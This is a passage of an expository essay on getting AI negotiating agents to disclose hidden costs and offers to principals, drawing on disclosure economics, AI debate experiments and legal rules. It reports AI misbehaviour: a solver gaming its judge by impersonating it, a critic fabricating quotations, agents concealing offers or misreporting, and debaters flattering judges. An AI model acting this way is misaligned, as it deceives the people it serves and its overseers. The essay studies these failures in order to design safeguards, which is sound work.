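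If the observer expects the safe project, the agent can gain by secretly gambling. It can reveal a good result and hide a bad one, because the observer will go on assuming that it chose the safe project. When the agent has a 50% chance of learning the result early, the gamble looks worth $45,000 on average, although it is actually worth $10,000 less than the safe project. An observer who understands this will expect the gamble and value it correctly, but still ends up with the worse project.

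Ben-Porath and colleagues then add a challenger who gains when the observer thinks less of the project, and who therefore reveals bad results. The agent chooses the best project if both are equally likely to have evidence, but becomes too cautious if the challenger is better informed. A principal's own AI agent that expects a well-informed critic might similarly pass over a good contract with one bad-looking clause and choose a worse contract that is easy to defend. The principal can reduce this risk by giving the agent the same access to documents as the critic and a chance to explain the clause.

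### When a second speaker makes the first more candid

A second speaker may tell the principal something new, but can also change what the first one says. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that the direction of this change depends on whether speaking or staying silent is costly.

A *disclosure cost* is the cost of speaking, regardless of what the listener then believes. Examples are the expense of legal review and the harm from revealing a secret recipe to competitors. The $40,000 the vendor would lose by disclosing its charges does not count, because it comes from the firm's reaction. A *concealment cost* falls on a speaker who withholds evidence. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A rule that made undisclosed terms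 unenforceable would have a similar effect on a vendor.

Consider an own agent that wants its principal to think well of a deal. It may or may not have evidence about the deal. If it does, the evidence implies some probability that the deal is good, and the agent can either show it or say nothing. The agent will show strong evidence and hide weak evidence, and the dividing line *t* satisfies

*belief after silence* = *t* − *c*

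where the belief is the probability that the principal gives to the deal being good, and *c* is the cost of disclosing. A concealment cost counts as a negative *c*. At the dividing line the agent does equally well either way. Speaking gives the principal a belief of *t* and costs the agent *c*, while silence leaves the principal with whatever they infer from hearing nothing.

Suppose hiding evidence is as bad for the agent as a fall of 10 percentage points in the principal's belief. At the dividing line between hiding and disclosing, silence must then offset this penalty by leaving the principal 10 points too optimistic. If a second speaker is added, the agent expects the additional information to pull the principal's belief, on average, towards what the agent already knows. The excess optimism shrinks and no longer offsets the penalty, so the agent discloses evidence that it would previously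 have hidden.

A disclosure cost has the opposite effect. At the dividing line, silence leaves the principal 10 points too pessimistic, and the agent accepts this to save the cost of speaking. The agent expects a second speaker to correct some of that pessimism without the agent having to speak, so silence becomes more attractive and the agent discloses less.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the deal is equally likely to be good or bad, the agent has a 50% chance of having evidence, and the strength of that evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A second source then has a 50% chance of settling the question and otherwise adds nothing.

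| Cost to the agent | Evidence disclosed when the agent speaks alone | Evidence disclosed when there is a second source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% |
| 10 points for concealing | 68% | 77% |
| 10 points for disclosing | 48% | 37% |

If neither disclosure nor concealment has a cost, a second speaker makes no difference to the agent, which tries to make the best impression it can. If concealment has a cost, a second speaker always benefits the principal by bringing new information and making the agent more open. If disclosure has a cost, the principal can be worse off with two speakers than with one, even if the two have opposite aims. Lowering the disclosure cost for both speakers can also hurt the principal, although lowering it would help if there were only one speaker.

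The counterparty's cost summary may therefore help even if no one reads it closely. Suppose the developer of the principal's agent pays a penalty whenever an audit shows that the agent hid a known drawback. The agent then has more reason to report the drawback itself if it expects the vendor's AI to write to the principal. The procedure's order is suitable, since Kartik and colleagues find the same effect when one speaker goes first and expects a well-informed speaker to follow.

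The critic has the opposite problem if it must document every objection at its own expense. It may drop its milder objections because it expects the principal to hear from the vendor as well. Paying the critic for its documentation time would remove that cost.

The result depends on assumptions that a contract may not satisfy. Each speaker's evidence must be independent of the other's given the truth, and Kartik and colleagues note that their conclusions change if everyone holds the same evidence. But the firm's agent and the vendor's AI both read the same renewal clause. The theory fits better where they know different things, such as when the firm's agent knows how much data the firm exports and the vendor knows what similar customers end up paying. The model also assumes that a speaker gains steadily as the listener's opinion improves, whereas a vendor waiting for a signature gains nothing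 until the firm's opinion is good enough to sign, and nothing more after that.

### Cross-examination and the right to reply

Opposing lawyers present evidence and also cross-examine each other's witnesses. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but warned that a lawyer can also use it to make the truth look like falsehood. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) built a model to find out which effect is stronger. They concluded that much depends on whether the witness's own lawyer may ask further questions afterwards, which is called *redirect examination*.

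In the model, a plaintiff must prove a claim. There may be one relevant document or two, and the second, if it exists, settles the case. A plaintiff whose first document is favourable and whose second is not will show only the first. The defendant may not have found the documents, but can question the plaintiff to suggest that something is missing. The plaintiff's answers are truthful but only partly informative, so an honest plaintiff can seem to be hiding something.

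The defendant's lawyer wants this to happen as often as possible, and therefore chooses questions that are more likely to produce a failed answer, stopping at the point where a failure only just persuades the judge. The judge is then evenly balanced, and a ruling against the plaintiff is no more likely to be right than one in the plaintiff's favour. The questioning therefore replaces some wrongful wins for the plaintiff with wrongful wins for the defendant, without improving accuracy. Both sides then put less effort into finding evidence, because evidence is less likely to win the case for the plaintiff and the defendant can use questions instead. As a result, accuracy falls.

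Redirect examination discourages unfair questions because the plaintiff's lawyer can clear up a misleading answer. Fluet and Lanzi illustrate the results with a numerical example, which is calculated from their model rather than drawn from real trials.

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail questioning | Plaintiffs hiding evidence who fail | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
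| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

A judge who could see all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time. In another version of the example, where questions more easily make a plaintiff look dishonest, accuracy is 71.7% with cross-examination alone and 76.0% when redirect is added, which is still slightly less accurate than no questioning. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that the sensible choice is between no questioning and cross-examination followed by redirect or a substitute for it, such as questions from the judge.

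In a deal, if a critic or the counterparty challenges a summary by a party's own agent, the agent should be able to reply. For example, if the critic writes that the summary "fails to address" termination rights, the agent should be able to answer that the contract doesn't restrict them. The loss of effort may matter less here than in court, because an AI can search a contract with little effort. Without that loss, one-sided questioning would leave accuracy unchanged in the model, and questioning with a right of reply would improve it.

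A neutral go-between could do the same job. Fluet and Lanzi mention a proposal for sexual assault hearings at American universities under which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask those most likely to clarify the case. A principal could have a separate program collect the critic's questions, remove the loaded ones and put the rest to both agents. The program could also block any question designed to draw out the principal's limit.

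### Laboratory comparisons

In the 1970s, well before most of these models, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began comparing the two kinds of trial in laboratory experiments. They later argued that inquisitorial procedures are better for finding the truth and adversarial ones are better for giving people a sense of justice.

Sevier (2014) tested the theory of opposed informants in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* and found that people's impressions are an unreliable guide to which procedure finds the truth. Litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system had produced depended heavily on whether they had won, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not depend on the result. A survey asking principals whether a cost summary was honest could have the same flaw. Principals who were happy with their deal might rate the summary highly,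 and those who regretted theirs might blame it.

Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) measured behaviour instead. In their experiment, people chose in turn how much care to take, whether to settle a dispute, and how much to spend on litigation. The inquisitorial procedure led to lower spending on litigation and fewer settlements, and it tended to strengthen deterrence. These results concern the cost of conflict more than the discovery of facts, but they suggest that opposed informants can be expensive. Every reply and counter-reply to a cost summary takes up the principal's time, even if the agents write them for almost nothing.

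Other experiments come closer to the problem of hidden costs. Block, Parker and colleagues compared the two procedures directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, Block and Parker (2000) used cases in which the decisive facts never emerged to test Shin's hypothesis that the two systems treat such cases in predictably different ways. A trial of cost summaries should likewise include cases in which the vendor leaves the renewal entry blank. A firm can avoid the renewal charge without learning its size by refusing to sign until the vendor fills in the entry. If it reads the blank as zero and signs, it will pay the charge in full.

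## AI debate experiments with judges who know less than the debaters

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers decide what each system is rewarded for, so they can make sure that each side gains by exposing flaws in the other's argument. A court has to work with whatever interests the two sides bring to it, and a principal cannot assume that a counterparty has this incentive.

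*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Because the reward is *zero-sum* (whatever one agent wins, the other loses), an agent always has a reason to point out its opponent's mistakes.

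In one example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the agents treat as decisive, not a full comparison of the two places.

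Debate can also help a judge find a single error in a large amount of detail. Irving and colleagues describe an argument over how many prime numbers lie below some very large number. If the first agent's total is wrong, its count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too. The opponent says which half, the agent splits that half again, and eventually they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The same method would work on a contract. Suppose a principal's agent claims that a contract with 64 clauses costs $300,000, and an opponent says it costs more. The agent puts a figure on each half of the contract, and the opponent picks a half whose figure is too low. After six rounds they reach one clause, which is all the principal has to read. The agent can't simply omit a hidden cost, because it has to put a figure on the half that contains it.

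Debate depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm this for any particular setting. They also say debaters must not be able to fake the material they reveal, since debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden. In their small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

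### A debate over a text the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put the judge of a debate in much the same position as a principal who has not seen the negotiation. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which only the debaters could read. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems.

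In an invented example, two debaters disagree about why the pilot in a story refuses to land. One has to argue that she fears an infection on the ground, and the other that she no longer trusts her orders. The judge begins at about 50% for each answer. Each debater writes an opening statement of up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation, without seeing the other's. The software highlights quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine. The first debater quotes the pilot asking how many people are sick. The judge moves to 65% for the infection and asks the second debater to explain the line. In the next round, the second debater quotes the sentence just before it, which shows that the pilot already knew the number and was testing whether the radio operator would lie. The judge moves to 85% for the orders and ends the debate.

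Several of the rules matter for a cost summary. The two debaters together can reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in a round, so the judge depends on what they select. The judge sees both new speeches at once, because a debater with the wrong answer often takes longer to write and the delay would give it away. The judge's score is

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at 85% after one extra round scores −0.28 if the favoured answer is right and −2.79 if it is wrong. The formula punishes overconfidence heavily and makes it sensible to stop once another round would add little.

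Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser who argued for one answer, chosen at random, and answered the judge's questions. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with the single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. When judges went wrong with a single adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of cases. This resembles the risk that a principal's own agent will leave something important out of its summary. When judges went wrong in debates, by contrast, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had stopped too early in 33%.

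When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for debate to show an advantage. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find gains with AI debaters and a text hidden from the judge, and the gains grew as the debaters became more persuasive. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge could see as much as the debaters. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller on those tasks, and debate did not reliably beat a judge who answered alone.

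Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this pattern to mean that some of debate's benefit comes from showing the judge evidence rather than from better checking. If so, a second account helps a principal most with things they cannot see, such as rejected offers or the vendor's billing habits, and less with clauses they could read in the contract. A program could copy those clauses into the cost summary and mark the wording as genuine, as highlighting did for the quotations shown to the judges.

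### One persuasive adviser

A principal who reads only their own agent's account has a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that AI users are often in this position, because they must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI advice affects people who already hold strong views. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, to judge 121 factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o used reference sources to argue opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question both copies. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

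| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's ten-point advantage in final accuracy was statistically significant overall, as was its fifteen-point advantage among mainstream judges, but its advantage of about five points among sceptical judges was not (p = 0.2). Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session became 20 points more confident in their wrong answers with a single adviser and 10 points more confident with a debate.

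Judges' average accuracy with a single adviser depends on how often the adviser argues for the wrong answer, which the researchers set at about half the time. Their figures imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% of judges kept that answer. If people had responded in the same way to an adviser that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time, they would have been more accurate with it than with debate. Elasky and colleagues similarly object that forcing an adviser to defend answers it would not endorse can make the single-adviser method look weaker than it is.

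A principal's own agent is probably right more often than that, since most of the negotiating agents that Pan and colleagues tested misreported to their users in only a small share of runs. An opponent that contradicted everything such an agent said could mislead the principal more often than it helped. The counterparty should therefore list costs instead of arguing against the deal, so that it has no reason to dispute what the agent has described correctly.

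### People improved, while AI judges gave mixed results

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who had to revise a belief rather than learn what was in a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The human experiments split 507 participants about evenly among five conditions, and roughly half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. In the debate conditions, each participant read only one debate. Several AI models also judged the debates.

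| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
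| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, for the worse |

There is firm evidence that people's answers improved after they read a debate, but not that debate worked better than a single adviser. The debate group started ten points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, but with about 100 people in each condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but accuracy on those questions was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing.

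The AI judges in the table were not told what to believe, and most already knew the facts, which left little for a debate to add. In another version, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate then significantly improved the judgments of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues think debate may work best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large, although they did not vary the gap directly.

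If a principal wants an AI assistant to read both summaries and say whether to sign, these results suggest testing it first on contracts with known costs, since reading a skilful argument made some models less accurate. Where several people must approve a deal, they could vote before they discuss it. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. In another condition, people discussed the debate together, and their accuracy was almost the same before the discussion (63.0%) as after it (62.2%).

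### AI critics that look for flaws

A principal who can't rely on the counterparty could use an AI critic instead. Elasky and colleagues tested this kind of critic. One AI system solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, which was free to agree, said whether it thought the solution was correct, and a weaker model then judged the solution. They compared this with a single adviser that defended its own solution without a critic. They scored judges by averaging their F1 for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

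| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

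With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, which was still significant. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic typically gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

These pairs differed from the others in that their critics were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and their judges checked what the critic said. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, when it tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Still, a principal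 could easily make the same mistake by noting that the critic and the agent disagree about a renewal charge and signing without reading the clause.

Adding a second adviser on the solver's side did not close the gap, so asking the principal's agent for another account of the deal would be a poor substitute for a critic. The critic's opening message produced almost all of the gain, and longer exchanges changed few verdicts.

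#### What critics learn when they are rewarded for winning

The critics in that study received no training for the role, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

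Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the later stages of training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy also stayed near this peak, which is more useful because in tasks without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

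The critic's behavior was less encouraging. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers had to impose limits of 50 to 150 words, which sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle error.

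Matters got worse with a weaker judge, which had its reasoning switched off and its answer limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, even though the reply was often loud and accusatory too.

This is a warning about a critic that is paid only if the principal refuses the deal. The company that runs it might tell it to be fair but also train it on which critiques led to a fee, and the training could override the instruction. A vendor's AI trained to close sales could likewise ignore a request to be frank about costs. Some defences are simple. A program can reject any quotation that does not match the contract, a word limit can keep the critic from overwhelming the reader, and the principal's agent can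 be allowed one short reply. Elasky and colleagues found that replies helped little, but their critics were free to agree and had not learned to win by any means available.

Training a critic by rewarding it for the truth is difficult. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whatever that verdict was. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to recognise wrong solutions well when it classified them itself. Paying contract critics a fee for confirmed findings avoids part of this difficulty, because the critic has to convince a lawyer or a program that a charge exists, rather than an impressionable reader.

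### Arguments too tangled to refute

Debate can fail even if both sides are fully opposed and the judge is careful. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw that its opponent can't find in a reasonable amount of time. For example, a vendor's AI might claim that the vendor's software will save a firm $100,000 a year and support this with a forecast of 200 linked steps. A critic might know from other customers' results that the total is implausible but be unable to say which step is wrong. If the critic says only that there must be an error somewhere, the principal can't tell whether the critic has good reason to think so or is bluffing.

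The original proposal avoided this by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can always succeed with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses vastly more, but they work only for a limited class of problems. In 2025, the same three researchers introduced *prover-estimator debate*, which covers the wider class of problems whose answers do not change because of small errors in the supporting claims. Its guarantee holds only on average across questions.

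*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for each individual question in the same class. Its protocol lets the opponent object that an argument is too fragile. Suppose both sides agree that a statistical method is sound if most of 90 published papers support it, and the first debater lists 60 that do. If the method is unsound, at most 45 papers support it, so at least 15 of the 60 are wrongly listed. An opponent who checks one of the 60 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false entry. The chance that ten independent checks all miss is at most about 6%.

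If the first debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the method, one false entry would overturn the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new protocol, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is this fragile. An honest debater therefore needs an argument that can survive a few mistakes.

The result is a mathematical proof, with no experiments on people or language models, and it fits some claims about a deal better than others. An estimate of savings based on what 60 other customers paid can still be roughly right if it contains a few errors, but a single clause can falsify the claim that a contract contains no charges beyond its price. Checking that kind of claim usually takes somebody who knows where to look. A counterparty that drafted the contract knows this, so a long contract hinders its cost summary less than a hired critic's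 search. A principal could also ask for the forecast in a form that is easy to sample, such as a list of past customers and their annual bills.

### Where a deal differs from a debate

A critic in debate training loses the round if it overlooks an error, but a vendor can win the contract by keeping quiet about its renewal charge. The experimental results therefore apply more directly to a hired critic than to a counterparty.

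A debater that wants to win honestly still has some freedom in what it says. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a mathematical model in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation and the other can challenge any report. The judge tolerates small errors, so the debater can shade every report slightly and still win. Each shaded report conveys little, but the amount of extra information the debater can pass to the judge grows with the number of rounds. Similarly, a vendor's AI could estimate each usage-based charge at the low end of a reasonable range, which would make the total too low even though no single estimate was false. Holland and colleagues propose checking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. A principal could do this by comparing the total of the vendor's estimates with what similar customers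 paid.

The experiments that measured judges' accuracy also needed questions with correct answers. The software contract has some of these, such as whether it contains an export charge and how the vendor calculates it. But part of the cost depends on what the principal cares about. Firms differ widely, for example, in how much they would pay to keep the right to leave a contract early.

Debate offers less protection on questions of this sort. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), had four language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before an AI judge. When told that the judge's views conflicted with their own, the models often switched to the side the judge would like. The actual judge had no such persona, and in about 85% of judgements on average it picked the same side of a question whoever argued for it. When debaters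 spoke one after the other, the second speaker had an advantage in all but one pairing of models. The study did not include human judges, who may respond differently.

A vendor's AI that knows the firm's priorities could likewise describe a clause in whatever way the firm would find easiest to accept. It should therefore state in the cost summary that the firm gives up its right to leave the contract early, and how often other customers have used that right, but let the firm decide what the right is worth. To limit any advantage from speaking last, both AIs could write their summaries before either sees the other's, as the debaters did with their opening statements.

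## Offers that lawyers and company boards may keep from those they represent

A counterparty has little reason to volunteer a hidden cost, but it usually wants the principal to hear of an offer that the agent concealed and the counterparty would still honour, such as the $11,500 bid for the used car. The difficulty is reaching the principal. Under American law, a lawyer who suspects that an offer never reached the other side's client generally may not deliver it to the client directly, but a company that wants to buy another can take its offer straight to the shareholders, and the board has to respond.

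### The no-contact rule

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which state courts adopt with some changes. Model Rule 4.2, the *no-contact rule*, bars a lawyer from discussing a matter with a person whom another lawyer represents in it, unless that other lawyer consents or the law or a court allows it. According to the official comment, which appears in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.2. Communication with person represented by counsel*, other lawyers might overreach or come between client and lawyer, and the client might reveal information without advice. The Justice Department's *Ethical Restraints of the ABA Code of Professional Responsibility* (1980) traces the rule to a nineteenth-century maxim and describes the main fear, that a trained lawyer can lead a layperson into making a damaging admission or settling for less than the case is worth.

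The New York City Bar's *Formal Opinion 2009-01* (2009) says that when a lawyer writes directly to the other side's client, copying the client's lawyer isn't enough to protect the client. The client's lawyer may be travelling when the copy arrives, and the client can answer an email immediately, before getting any advice. The opinion also says that a client is entitled to a buffer against the other side's lawyer.

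The rule applies even when the client's own lawyer is holding back an offer. The New York County Lawyers' Association's *Ethics Opinion 235* (1925) considers a case in which a lawyer thinks a settlement offer is unfair and refuses to show it to the client. Under the opinion, the lawyer who made the offer may not take it to the client in person, even after telling the other lawyer the time and place so that he can attend. The committee reasoned that the client chose a lawyer whose judgement he trusted, so that judgement should prevail. In Texas, *Opinion 57* (1953) likewise forbids a joint letter to the lawyer and the client suggesting that they discuss a compromise.

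Lawyers now have much less freedom to withhold an offer. By 1974, the same association (NYCLA) held in *Ethics Opinion 625* that a lawyer must tell the client about an offer. A version of the professional rules reprinted by PLI requires lawyers to report settlement and plea offers promptly. But the other side still can't make sure that the client hears about its offer. Under an ABA opinion quoted in the State Bar of Michigan's *CI 892*, a lawyer may not send an offer to the opposing client, even with reason to believe that the client's lawyer isn't relaying offers. The lawyer may, however, send it to the court.

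The rule in effect lets the client's lawyer veto contact. *Communicating With Another Lawyer's Client* (Leubsdorf, 1979) examines this veto and the client's interests. The contact would expose a lawyer's failure to pass on an offer, but that same lawyer must consent to it, and the client cannot waive the rule alone. Protecting the client may not be the rule's only purpose. *Beyond the No-Contact Rule* (Cohen) argues that rules of this kind often aim to protect absent lawyers or clients as much as the person contacted.

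The North Carolina State Bar allows the parties themselves to negotiate with each other whether or not their lawyers agree, but authorities differ on how much a lawyer may help. Hricik (2022) describes *Panora v. Deenora* (2021), in which a defence lawyer doubted that the plaintiff's lawyer was forwarding offers and advised his client to send one directly. The client did, and a federal court in New York called the advice unethical, citing a 2011 ABA opinion. Yet Mondaq's *Court Bars Defendant's Direct Communications With Law Firm Customers* summarises the same opinion as letting lawyers suggest such contact and advise on what to say, provided they do not overreach. New York Legal Ethics' *City Bar Reverses Stand on Adverse Client Contact* reports a position in between, under which a lawyer may help if the contact was the client's idea, but may not help the client to seek confidential information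 or to press the other person to act without legal advice.

The no-contact rule governs lawyers, so it wouldn't stop a car buyer's AI from writing to the seller. The rule could matter when a lawyer negotiates through an AI, because the older New York wording also forbids a lawyer to "cause another to communicate" with the other side's client. A principal represented only by an AI agent has no lawyer, so a different restriction applies instead. Under the old ABA code, a lawyer could not advise an unrepresented person with opposing interests, except to suggest that they get a lawyer. A hospital's lawyer could therefore have told a patient without a lawyer that the hospital would accept $2,500, but not that $2,500 was a good settlement.

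The same distinction would suit AI agents. A counterparty's AI may have far more information about the deal than the principal does, and it can keep a conversation going for as long as the principal will answer. Such conversations create most of the danger that the no-contact rule addresses. A message with a price, the terms and an expiry date leaves much less room for overreaching.

### Missouri v. Frye

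In August 2007, Missouri charged Galin Frye with driving with a revoked licence. He had three earlier convictions for the same offence, so the new charge was a felony. On November 15 the prosecutor wrote to Frye's lawyer offering a choice of two plea bargains, both open until December 28. The lawyer didn't tell Frye about either. On December 30 police arrested Frye again for driving with a revoked licence, and he later pleaded guilty to the original felony without a deal.

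| | Charge | Maximum sentence | Prosecutor's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | Felony | 4 years | 3-year sentence with 10 days in jail, no position on probation |
| Second offer | Misdemeanour | 1 year | 90 days |
| Plea without a deal | Felony | 4 years | 3-year sentence with 10 days in jail, no position on probation |

The judge sentenced Frye to three years in prison. Frye testified that he would have accepted the misdemeanour offer if he had known about it.

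In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the constitutional right to effective counsel generally requires defence lawyers to tell their clients about formal plea offers whose terms may be favourable. The Court noted that guilty pleas account for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions, so the right to a fair trial does little to protect most defendants.

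Frye still had to show that the failure had harmed him, which meant showing a reasonable probability that he would have accepted the offer and that neither the prosecutor nor the judge would then have blocked the deal. The Court thought he would have accepted, because he later pleaded guilty to a more serious charge. But Missouri prosecutors could apparently withdraw an offer even after a defendant had accepted it, and Frye's new arrest gave the prosecutor a reason to do so. The Court sent the case back to the Missouri courts to settle the question.

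Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called this test "retrospective crystal-ball gazing posing as legal analysis". A car seller who learned a month later that their agent had turned down $11,500 would face the same problem. They would have to show that they would have accepted the offer and that the buyer would still have paid after inspecting the car. A right to complain afterwards is therefore much less useful than hearing about the offer while it is open.

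Scalia also asked about a lawyer who tells clients to refuse all but the best offers in order to build a reputation as a hard bargainer. The lawyer's future clients may get better deals, but the present client bears the risk. An AI developer could have a similar reason to make its agents stubborn. If one model negotiates for a million people, a reputation for refusing early offers might help them as a group, while an individual user loses an offer they would have been happy to take. That user needs to hear about the offer even if the agent's general policy is sensible.

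#### Putting offers on the record

The prosecutor in Frye's case could not easily have discovered the problem. A defendant's discussions with a lawyer are confidential, and the Court accepted that the prosecution therefore has little or no notice when something goes wrong. The prosecutor can't tell whether a defendant rejected an offer or never saw it. A counterparty's AI would also be unable to tell when an agent had concealed an offer, so it needs a routine way to deliver every serious offer to the person the agent represents.

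The Court suggested three precautions, mainly to protect the state against invented claims. The parties can document formal offers and what happens to them. States can require all offers to be in writing, as New Jersey already did. Courts can also put offers on the record before a trial or a later plea. Arizona courts often held such hearings before trial, and New Jersey's rules required the two lawyers to discuss any plea offers early in the case and report on the discussion in open court with the defendant present.

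Since 2012, federal courts have also held short hearings for this purpose. The prosecutor describes any formal offers, and the judge asks the defendant whether he has discussed them with his lawyer and wants to refuse them. In *United States v. Braxton* (2015), the trial judge confirmed that the defendant knew about an offer, but also told him repeatedly that he would be unwise to refuse it. The defendant pleaded guilty, and a federal appeals court set the plea aside because federal rules forbid judges from taking part in plea discussions. A platform that shows a principal an offer should likewise confirm that the principal has seen it, but leave it to others to recommend whether to accept.

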